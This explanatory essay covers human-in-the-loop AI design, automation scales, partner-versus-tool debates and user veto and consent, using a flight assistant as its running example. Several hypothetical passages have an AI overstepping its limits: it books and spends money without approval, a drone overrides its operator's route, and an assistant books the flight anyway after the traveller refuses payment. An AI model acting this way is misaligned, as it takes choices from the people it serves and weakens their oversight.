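# Human-in-the-loop and partnered AI systems: user control, transparency and trust

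## Background: sharing decisions with automated systems

Human-in-the-loop design is the practice of building an automated system so that a person takes part in its decisions. Engineers began working on it in the 1970s, for undersea robots and aircraft cockpits. It now arises on phones and laptops, because AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) often stop to ask for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that these requests blur the line between using a system and overseeing it.

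Suppose an airline has just cancelled a traveller's evening flight home, and she has an assistant on her phone that can search for seats, pay for them and change a booking. Its designers could divide the decision between assistant and traveller in at least four ways. The assistant could list the available flights and leave the booking to her. It could pick a flight and ask for her approval before booking it. It could pick a flight and tell her that it will book it in ten minutes unless she stops it. Or it could book a flight without asking and then send her the new itinerary.

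The same software could support all of these arrangements. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement, and treat this as a choice separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

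### In the loop and on the loop

The flight assistant is an automated agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set. Authority is the power to decide what happens. When the assistant asks and waits, the traveller has authority over the booking and is "in the loop", because the system cannot complete the decision until she acts. When it counts down ten minutes, she is "on the loop", because the system proceeds unless a person watching it intervenes. She can still stop the booking, but only if she sees the message in time.

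Baum and Laux define this distinction causally in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026). According to the summary in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), they call the contribution of a person in the loop constitutive because the process generates no output without it. They call the contribution of a person on the loop corrective because that person is outside the default causal chain but can prevent, modify or override its output. On this account the two roles differ in kind, so monitoring a system more closely does not turn a person on the loop into a person in the loop.

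When an assistant books travel before telling the traveller, she has no part in the decision. She can still undo the booking if the fare allows free cancellation, but otherwise she can only learn what was booked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, that turning to the user after an irreversible action notifies her but gives her no control.

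Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields that give the person different jobs. In aviation the person must prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the person must authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning the person gives feedback that helps to train the model. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies the term to systems in which the AI drives the decision and people step in selectively, sometimes to approve and sometimes only to monitor. It uses "AI in the loop" for systems in which the person decides and the AI only assists. This usage would include the ten-minute countdown but not the plain list of flights. The strict sense covers the list but not the countdown, because a traveller who works from a list has to make the booking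 herself.

The usual arrangement may be changing. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that keeping a person in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to people on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted humans in the loop at first and thought firms could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. These are expectations, not measurements of how firms have set up their systems.

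Reliance means acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. A traveller with forty people ahead of her at the service desk may accept the flight an assistant suggests while doubting that it is the best one. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) distinguishes complying with a decision that the automation proposes from relying on an action that it takes. Reliance in the broader sense covers both accepting the suggested flight and letting a countdown run until the assistant books it.

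### Ten levels of automation

The four versions of the assistant are points on a longer scale of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator might guide the arm by hand or define a sequence of movements, such as taking a nut off a bolt, for the computer to run. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

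The wording of the levels has changed. In 1978, the lowest levels described a human who does the whole process until the computer takes over to carry out the decision (*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations*, 2019). Sheridan's simplified 1992 version begins with a computer that gives no help (reproduced in Inagaki, *Adaptive Automation*, 2003). Here is that version in plain words, with the flight assistant alongside.

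| Level | What the computer does | The flight assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Plays no part; the traveller finds and books a flight alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every flight with a free seat |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists three flights |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends the 7.10 flight |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Books the 7.10 if she says yes |
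| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Books the 7.10 in ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Books, then sends the itinerary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Books, and shows the change if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Books, and messages her only if its own rules rate the change as important |
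| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Books and reports nothing |

Up to level 5, the traveller must approve the booking or make it herself. At level 6, she can only veto a booking that would otherwise go ahead. If she has fallen asleep, an assistant at level 5 will book nothing, and she may lose the last seat, while one at level 6 will spend her money on a flight she has never seen. The step from level 5 to level 6 is also where the scale passes from a person in the loop to a person on the loop.

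From level 1 to level 4, the person makes the final choice and carries it out, but the computer plays a growing part in shaping the options. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

Regulators and designers soon used the scale in practice, although *Modeling Human–System Interaction* maintains that the original paper was never meant to guide system design. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, lists the same ten levels and adds that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. That is level 4, one step below a system that acts once the person approves.

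Newer scales follow the same pattern. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces such scales from 1978 through the levels of driving automation to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Critics of the ten-level scale include Shneiderman (2020), who objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that a single line implies that more automation means less human control.

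### Four stages of a decision

Giving the flight assistant a single level of automation would explain little about how it arrived at the 7.10. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so one system can have a different level at each stage.

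Inagaki gives examples for each stage. A simple radar displays all the information it gathers, whereas a more heavily automated system filters it. For example, if an engine catches fire during take-off, an airliner may delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots must decide whether to take off. For analysis, an everyday example is a notebook computer that estimates its remaining battery life. For choosing, an expert system that presents several possible diagnoses, with a degree of belief for each, is at level 2 or 3, while one that presents only the most likely diagnosis is at level 4.

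He also places the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft, at level 4. It advises them to climb or descend, and they are supposed to begin within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. The system cannot move the aircraft itself. One machine can offer several levels at the stage of acting. For example, a photocopier's user can have it sort and staple the copies or do that work herself.

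The flight assistant can also work at different levels for different tasks. Suppose it collects timetables, prices and the traveller's calendar by itself, and discards every connection shorter than an hour without telling her. That puts it near the top of the scale for gathering information. It then estimates how likely she is to make each remaining connection and shows the estimate only if she asks, which corresponds to level 8 for analysis. It recommends one flight, at level 4, and books it after she approves, at level 5. She is in the loop for the booking, but she never sees the fifty-minute connection that she has made every month for years, because the assistant has already discarded it.

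Another traveller might do the reverse, searching for flights, comparing them and picking one himself, then leaving the payment, the seat and the refund claim to the assistant. The first three stages are then almost manual and the last is almost automatic. Parasuraman and colleagues want designers to choose among such combinations chiefly by their effects on human performance, and then by other criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new coordination tasks.

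### The argument for giving users a say

Scales and stages describe ways to divide a decision, but they give no reason to prefer one division to another. The argument below, for systems that work as partners and give users a real say, is a reconstruction. It combines claims from design standards, research on automation and recent work on AI agents, and does not come from any single author.

1. Users know or want things that the system does not.
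2. Given a say, users correct more errors than they add.
3. They can do so only if the system shows them what matters.
4. They can do so only if they rely on the system to the right degree.
5. They can do so only if the records that they and the system use are sound.

Therefore designers should build systems that meet the conditions in (3) to (5) and that give users a say.

The claim in (1) covers both facts and wishes. The traveller's calendar may list a dinner but not show that she would happily miss it, and no database records that she would rather sleep in her own bed than get a cheaper fare. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes human oversight as a way to fix errors, bring in the user's context, preferences and expertise, and let an agent adapt when requirements change partway through a task.

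Premise (2) is that users' helpful interventions outnumber their harmful ones. A traveller with a say may stop the assistant from booking a flight to the wrong airport, but she may also misread the departure time and refuse the only flight that would have got her home. "Error" here must include a valid ticket that does not serve her purpose, since otherwise much of what she knows under (1) would not affect the count.

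The conditions in (3), (4) and (5) all have counterparts in the FAA's standard. It requires automation to keep users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. It calls for training that teaches users when to question the automation, so that they neither accept every recommendation nor ignore or switch off a useful system. It also calls for a way to check the information that goes into the system. The standard's example is a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft from two kinds of radar. A failure could come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines them, and the user needs to be able to tell bad input from a bad setup. The traveller has a similar but smaller problem if the airline's database still offers a seat that someone bought an hour ago. The assistant then recommends a flight she cannot take, and she approves it because of the same error.

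The conclusion does not specify what form the user's say should take. It could be advice, consent or a veto, so a designer who accepts the whole argument must still choose between levels 5 and 6. The argument also justifies the user's say only on the ground that it leads to better decisions, but people offer other reasons for it. The FAA's standard forbids automation to remove the user from command, partly because automation can fail and partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites some researchers who defend semi-autonomous systems as a way to retain human agency. Someone who values agency for its own sake could want the traveller to have a say even if (2) were false and the assistant booked better flights without her.

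## Partner or tool

None of the five premises contains the word "partner". An assistant that shows the traveller what matters, works from sound records and waits for her approval could meet all their conditions and still be just a well-designed tool. For "partner" to be more than a friendlier name for such a tool, it has to refer to something extra that a designer could build or leave out.

The hope for such a partnership is older than the levels of automation. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people and computers to work closely together, with people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses, choosing the criteria and judging the results. Nobody could work this way with the computers of the time. Licklider's example is a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer's help. The commander formulates a problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following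 week, the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate an answer, which comes out on 20 feet of paper.

Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still thinking, and to help them formulate a problem as well as solve it. A traveller who asks for "flights home tonight" has already formulated her problem. An assistant would come closer to what Licklider had in mind if it pointed out that her first meeting tomorrow is at noon, so a morning flight would also work. But in his partnership, people set all the goals and do all the judging, so someone who dislikes the word "partner" could accept nearly all of his proposal.

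### What team members owe one another

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, set a stricter standard for partnership, based on how people coordinate with each other. It has four requirements. The participants must agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

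They call the agreement a Basic Compact, and it often goes unspoken. It commits each party to relax some of its own short-term goals for the sake of the team's, to repair misunderstandings, and to give a signal before dropping out. Drivers on a motorway have such a compact. Someone rushing a passenger to hospital may break the rules of the road, but can switch on the hazard lights to warn other drivers not to expect normal behaviour.

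Common ground takes effort to maintain. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander called a staff member to make sure they had seen it, because he couldn't tell from the display.

Automation often fails to alert people to a growing problem. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without the crew noticing. They may discover the problem only when the automation is close to its limit, and then take over too late or unprepared. A human co-pilot who had to push harder and harder on the controls would normally mention it. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms typically go off too early or too late.

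They also concede that no automation that existed or was expected soon could enter fully into a Basic Compact. At best, they thought, an agent might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does. Language models have since removed part of the obstacle, because a traveller can now discuss a change of plan with her assistant in ordinary sentences. But the Compact is a commitment that can require a party to give up a goal of its own, and it is unclear what that would mean for a program. A designer can still build in the behaviour that such a commitment would produce, for example by having the assistant tell the traveller that it cannot finish the booking instead of silently stopping.

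Groom and Nass (2007) argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates.

### Three demands, shown in one robot

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set aside what a machine is and ask what people and machines need from each other when they share a task. They make three demands:

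- **Observability:** each party can see the other's relevant status and what it knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each can rely on the other's actions when planning its own.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The demands apply to both parties, so in principle the machine should also be able to observe, predict and direct the person. Some of the help they give each other is essential because one of them cannot do the work alone. Other help is optional but makes the work go better, such as one telling the other that it has started to rain.

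Johnson and colleagues tried the approach in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which remote operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. DARPA imposed a network delay of at least half a second, so the operator could do little to keep the robot balanced and the team had to automate its walking. The robot could not recognise the hose, so the operator identified it.

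Observability was a problem because the robot's hand covered the hose while gripping it. The team gave the operator a three-dimensional model of the scene, based on the robot's estimates, which the operator could view from any side. In the five hose runs, the operator changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per run. The model also contained a virtual hose, which drifted out of line with the camera image when the robot's estimates were off. The operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back into place.

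To make the robot's movements predictable, the display showed a virtual arm in its new position before the real one moved, coloured green if the robot could reach that position and red if not. The virtual arm also made the robot easier to direct, because the operator could move it with the mouse instead of setting each joint. The operator used it for 99% of arm commands. The team kept the joint-by-joint controls for the remaining 1%, and would have failed three of the five runs without them.

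A failed shortcut shows why the operator needed all three. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot play it back. The attempts kept failing because the robot could not check its own grasp and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time and displayed each action in advance. This let the operator spot problems before they happened, but the only response available was to abort and write a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used 50 scripts during the five hose runs, and the operator intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

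Johnson and colleagues were part of the winning team, which scored 52 points against 39 for the runner-up in a field of 26. The result is weak evidence about coactive design itself, because the teams also differed in software and skill. The history of the script is better evidence, since it compares three versions of one system, although the paper gives no failure counts for the first two. It is mostly evidence about a person directing a machine, because the machine did hardly any of the directing in the hose task.

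### The case for better tools

Ben Shneiderman, the computer scientist who objected to the single scale of automation, was already arguing against machine partners in early 1997, when he held several public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. According to his own account in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Maes promoted software agents that could "take initiative" because they knew the user's interests, while he wanted software that its users could understand and control.

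*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* replaces the single scale with two separate axes, automation and human control, so a system can have a lot of both. One of its examples is a device that gives pain relief to patients after surgery.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
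| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within limits that prevent an overdose | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the machine chooses a suitable dose from sensors and patient data |

Shneiderman usually favours designs that combine high automation with high human control. He makes exceptions for airbags, which have to deploy before anyone could approve it, and for activities such as playing the piano, which people want the satisfaction of doing themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of the first is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. To prevent the second, he favours locks that keep drunk drivers from starting their cars.

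Within any single choice, however, automation and control still trade off against each other. Both can be high overall because they apply to different parts of the decision. The patient decides when to ask for pain relief, and the machine sets the dose. Either the patient or the machine must still have authority over each part, and the machine has it when the patient squeezes the trigger too soon after the last dose. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without those measures, placing a product on his chart is a matter of judgement.

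His case against teammates rests partly on responsibility. People answer for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. He also thinks that designers who model a machine on a colleague will neglect what machines are unusually good at, such as sensing and displaying large amounts of information. He expects the future to belong to "supertools" such as surgical devices, remotely operated drones and the control rooms for Mars rovers. For an older person who finds it hard to clear the table, he would build a small dishwasher into or beside the table, because he thinks a robot that carried the plates away would erode that person's agency.

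In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings cite Shneiderman's approach but don't answer it point by point. Their reason for wanting more than a tool is that people often lack the time or ability to understand what a machine is about to do and step in. They expect people to work with AI systems as autonomous partners, and they want leadership to be able to pass between the two, which might sometimes put people in a role subordinate to a machine. In disaster relief, a drone might reject its operator's proposed route and explain the danger, or suggest that the team on the ground move.

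The experiments they cite give this only partial support. In one, a scheduling agent replaced a team's leader and let several members choose the actions they preferred. Their choices were poor for the team as a whole because the agent did not understand their constraints and often could not warn them of the consequences. In another, a person mediated between the agent and the rest of the team. This arrangement performed best, beating even an all-human team. The result favors combining people and machines, but the successful team had a human go-between.

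### Where the disagreement changes a design

Much of this dispute is about words. Shneiderman wants systems to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, which is very close to observable, predictable and directable. He also recommends continuous displays of the objects that matter and small, reversible actions. The virtual hose fits that description well, and a remotely operated robot with an information-rich display is close to his examples of a supertool. If two designers would build the same screen, the design doesn't depend on which of them calls the robot a teammate.

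What a system is called could still affect its users. Shneiderman suggests that calling a driver-assistance system "Autopilot" may have encouraged Tesla drivers to be less vigilant. "Partner" might mislead people in a similar way, but he reports no test of this.

The two sides do disagree about initiative. An agent of the kind Maes described might start looking for another flight as soon as the airline cancelled the first, while a strict tool would wait for the traveller to open it. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot, from a 2001 thesis by Fong, that took the initiative in asking for help. When it met an obstacle it could not interpret, it sent the operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator took too long to reply, the robot decided for itself. It drew on the operator's knowledge as a partner would, but it did not need the operator's consent.

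They also differ over when a machine may resist a person. Shneiderman accepts this under fixed rules. Pilots, for instance, cannot engage reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground, a rule they can learn before they fly. The drone that rejects a route relies on its own estimate of the risk, which the operator may be unable to predict. A designer who accepts refusals based on such estimates could let the flight assistant refuse to book a tight connection, while one who does not would have it warn the traveller and then book the flight if the traveller insists.

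Adaptation may be the hardest case because both camps want predictability, and, as Klein and colleagues observed, making an agent more adaptable can make it less predictable. Shneiderman praises the simple thermostat, which displays the room temperature and the setting and then holds the temperature the resident has chosen, though he does not object to thermostats that learn people's schedules. Ramchurn and colleagues describe one that learns the resident's preferences. If those preferences change too quickly, the thermostat always lags behind them, and the resident may turn it off.

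A partner differs from a good tool mainly in that it takes initiative, uses its own judgement to resist the user, and adapts to the person. Designers can include any of these features without the others. The argument for giving users a say does not depend on these features, because a tool can show people what matters and wait for their decision. Each feature can also make it harder for users to know what the system will do, and therefore how far to rely on it.

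### What people say they want

Workers seem to like the idea of partnership. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) surveyed workers about 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports that these workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI agents. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. Workers may know things about a task that the experts missed, but they may also enjoy the work or want to protect their jobs, so the difference does not show that either group was wrong.

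Wheeler and colleagues looked beyond paid work. They gave 289 US adults who had used AI before descriptions of everyday tasks. Each person judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area of life | Average amount of automation wanted (0–4) |
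|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

The averages don't show how much people disagreed. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for complete automation and 18.7% were for none. For mental health, nearly a third were for none. People were most willing to delegate in the area that includes the flight assistant, but even there only 21.1% of answers were for complete automation.

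People who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, and those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less. After controlling for other factors, the amount of human-AI collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much automation they wanted. That fits Shneiderman's claim that human involvement and automation are not opposite ends of a single scale. This support is modest because the question was about how much collaboration a task needs, not who should have control.

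The researchers also asked survey respondents who wanted at least some automation to describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. Of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, 66.2% included a request for help or collaboration and 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, with some including both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved a right to review, approve, choose or override. One person, for example, wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Only 3.3% included a request for transparency, such as sources, reasons or proof that the AI had followed instructions.

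Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted to keep oversight or final authority. The 8.8% figure only weakly supports "often", although some of the answers about collaboration may imply the same wish. The figure also doesn't show that the other 91.2% would give up control, because the question did not mention oversight and people tend to leave out what they take for granted. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans directly in 2025, a majority said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

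All of these people were judging imagined assistants, and most of Wheeler and colleagues' sample already used AI often and felt positive about it. Someone who has never lost money to a wrong booking may ask for less control than she would want after losing some, and someone who asks to approve everything may change her mind after dozens of requests. Surveys like these can show which activities people want to keep for themselves, which matters to anyone who values agency for its own sake. But they cannot test premise (2), because a traveller may want to make the final choice of flight and still pick a worse one than the assistant would have.

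## What counts as a vote

Wheeler and colleagues group the rights to review, approve, choose and override into a single category, but these rights give people very different amounts of power. A traveller who may only review a booking can read it and complain. If the assistant needs her approval, she can prevent the booking by not responding.

A vote is any formal say that a person has over a system's decision, from advice that the system may ignore to a refusal that it must obey. There are six main kinds.

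| Vote | What the user does | If the user is silent | Does it bind the system? | Before or after the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | States a preference, such as an aisle seat | The system decides without it | No | Before |
| Choice among options | Picks one of the flights on offer | The system books nothing | Yes, but only within the list | Before |
| Consent | Says yes to an action that cannot happen without it | The system does nothing | Yes | Before |
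| Veto | Stops an action that would otherwise go ahead | The system goes ahead | Yes, if it arrives in time | Before, or while the action is under way |
| Override | Replaces the system's decision with her own | The system's decision stands | Yes, as far as she can still change the effects | Before or after |
| Standing rule | Sets a limit in advance, such as never paying more than £300 | The rule keeps applying | Yes, if the system recognises the cases it covers | Before, sometimes by months |

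The effect of silence is what separates consent from a veto, just as it separates level 5 from level 6 on the ten-level scale.

A request for advice can easily look like a request for consent. The robot in Fong's thesis did not wait indefinitely for an answer, so its operator was only giving advice. An operator who always replied promptly might never have found this out.

A silent user may also not have seen the message. Cheng and Cheng treat the choice of channel as part of the design for reasons like this. They would send urgent requests by text message or Slack and the rest by email. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that an agent deciding whether to ask, wait or act has to allow for slow replies and for actions already under way. An emailed request with a ten-minute limit for a veto hardly gives the traveller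 a vote if they check their inbox twice a day.

An override takes more work than a veto because the person has to supply an alternative. She can refuse the 7.10 flight with one word, but to replace it she has to find another flight and get the assistant to book it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review for the US Air Force, cites a study of airline pilots who reported problems with overriding automation. More than 75% of those problems involved reprogramming the automation, and the rest involved taking manual control.

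A standing rule covers a class of decisions and can determine which other vote applies to them. The traveller might want the assistant to ask before it spends more than £300 and to tell her afterwards if it spends less. How well the rule works depends on how well the assistant understands it, including whether the £300 includes the price of a checked bag.

Systems could also derive such rules from past votes. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system may be able to automate them safely. But a traveller who has approved twenty cheap flights, perhaps after reading the details of each, has not agreed to give up her say over the next one. The assistant could propose the rule and let her accept or refuse it, and her decision would then count as a vote.

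### Four conditions for an effective vote

A vote may achieve nothing even if it binds the system and arrives in time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet to be effective. The paper treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need to be able to disregard a program's score for an applicant. The overseer also needs epistemic access, enough knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.

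Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone overseeing a fleet of driverless cars may lose this ability if the job is so uneventful that almost anyone's mind would wander. Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system could have all the other qualifications and use them to do harm.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control make a person morally responsible, and that fitting intentions then make the oversight effective. All of this comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Some measures can both help and hinder oversight. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand.

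Sterz and colleagues wrote about people with a duty to oversee something, and a traveller booking her own flight has no such duty. Her intentions can still be a poor fit for the decision, for instance if she most wants to get the message off her screen.

### Hard cases

Suppose the assistant displays a stop button that works only after the payment has gone through. The traveller has no causal power over the payment, however alert and well informed she is. She may be able to stop later steps, such as an automatic hotel booking, and to get her money back if the fare is refundable. The button therefore gives her a veto over those steps and, at most, an override of the payment. Sterz and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which the person has only a split second to override and may be unable to press the button in time.

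A traveller whose assistant offers her three flights has power only over which of the three she takes. If she doesn't know which flights the assistant discarded, she also lacks epistemic access. Narrowing the options can still help. Sterz and colleagues cite a method called conformal prediction, in which a machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. On certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person had to choose from that set.

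That method suits questions with a correct answer. Such a guarantee is harder to offer for the traveller's favourite fifty-minute connection, because whether it belongs on the list depends on a habit the assistant may not know about. If she could answer "none of these" and look through the discarded flights, she would regain most of the choice she lost when the list was narrowed.

A system can obey a refusal and still do something the user didn't want. Suppose the traveller refuses to let the assistant charge £400 to her card, and it books the same flight with her air miles. Her refusal changed how the flight was paid for but didn't stop the booking. Sometimes people want this. Feng and colleagues describe a research agent whose user does not supply the access key for an analysis tool, so the agent reworks the analysis to do without it. But a traveller who refused because she no longer wanted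 to go would be furious to find the flight booked.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, hold that human choices must shape the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI system's diagnosis, for example, the system must let the doctor change it and then use the revised version. To meet that standard, the flight assistant would have to find out whether the traveller was refusing the payment or the trip before booking anything.

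A control connected to nothing does not count as a vote, whatever its user knows or intends, because it has no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and give as examples a broken stop button and a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Such a control may still affect how much people trust a system. Lacking a real choice can also change how people see their own role in events. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

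Some controls work in one mode and not in another. Olson describes an Airbus A300 that crashed at Nagoya in April 1994 after the co-pilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots tried to continue the landing while the automation used the aircraft's trim to climb. At the time, pilots could not override the A300's autopilot by pushing against it on the controls. The crew could not work out what was causing the trouble, and 264 people died. The pilots could have regained control by disengaging the autopilot, but they did not know they needed to.

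### Pilots who had to consent

A system that needs a person's consent must get it before acting and must treat silence as a refusal, so consent may look like the safest vote to give people. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred "management by consent", most often because it kept them in control. When time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical, they moved towards an alternative, "management by exception", in which the automation can start an action on its own.

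Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots used their consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on matters such as altitude and route. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot had to detect to refuse the automation's proposed action or intervene.

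Some of the conflicts were in the goal, and others were in how the automation carried it out. Olson and Sarter (1999) had explained this distinction earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself was at fault. It might break another restriction or tell the crew to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation did less or more than the pilot expected, or did the task in a way the pilot didn't want.

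The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson's review describes how this can happen on a 757. When a pilot changes the landing runway in the flight computer, the computer deletes the altitude limits for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. The pilot agreed only to change the runway, and often doesn't notice that the limits are gone.

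Olson cites his own doctoral research in a simulator, apparently the same experiment, in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it. He blames the page's layout, which was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Other pilots, whose system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, were less likely to spot the impossible instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or tried to fix an autopilot they presumed was faulty.

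In the thesis *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with between 600 and 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automatic loading went wrong. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. Olson also links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and to low trust in the automation, so distrusting the automation evidently did not make pilots good at checking it.

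All the pilots worked under management by consent, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better or worse with a veto. It does show that experienced people who have the power to refuse, and presumably want to use it well, can still approve something they would have rejected had they understood it. Olson and Sarter blame both poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Better displays might therefore have made the same consent procedure more effective. However, the pilots faced a conflict in every descent. Conflicts are far rarer in ordinary flying, where it would be easier to stop looking for them.

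### Five roles for the user

Most people who use AI agents give several kinds of vote during one task. Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, which describe these mixtures of votes as roles for the user. They illustrate all five roles with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

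| Role, from least to most agent autonomy | How the research proceeds | The user's main votes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches, summaries and code | Consent to anything the agent proposes to do |
| Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks | Choice of who does what; override by editing or taking over the agent's work |
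| Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Advice; a veto by pausing the work; requests for changes |
| Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and turns to the user when it is stuck or needs a sign-off | Standing rules about what needs approval; consent in those cases |
| Observer | The agent does everything and keeps a log | An emergency switch that turns off the whole agent |

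*Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues. In the older scale, the "consultant" is the AI system rather than the user, and it contributes only when a person calls on it.

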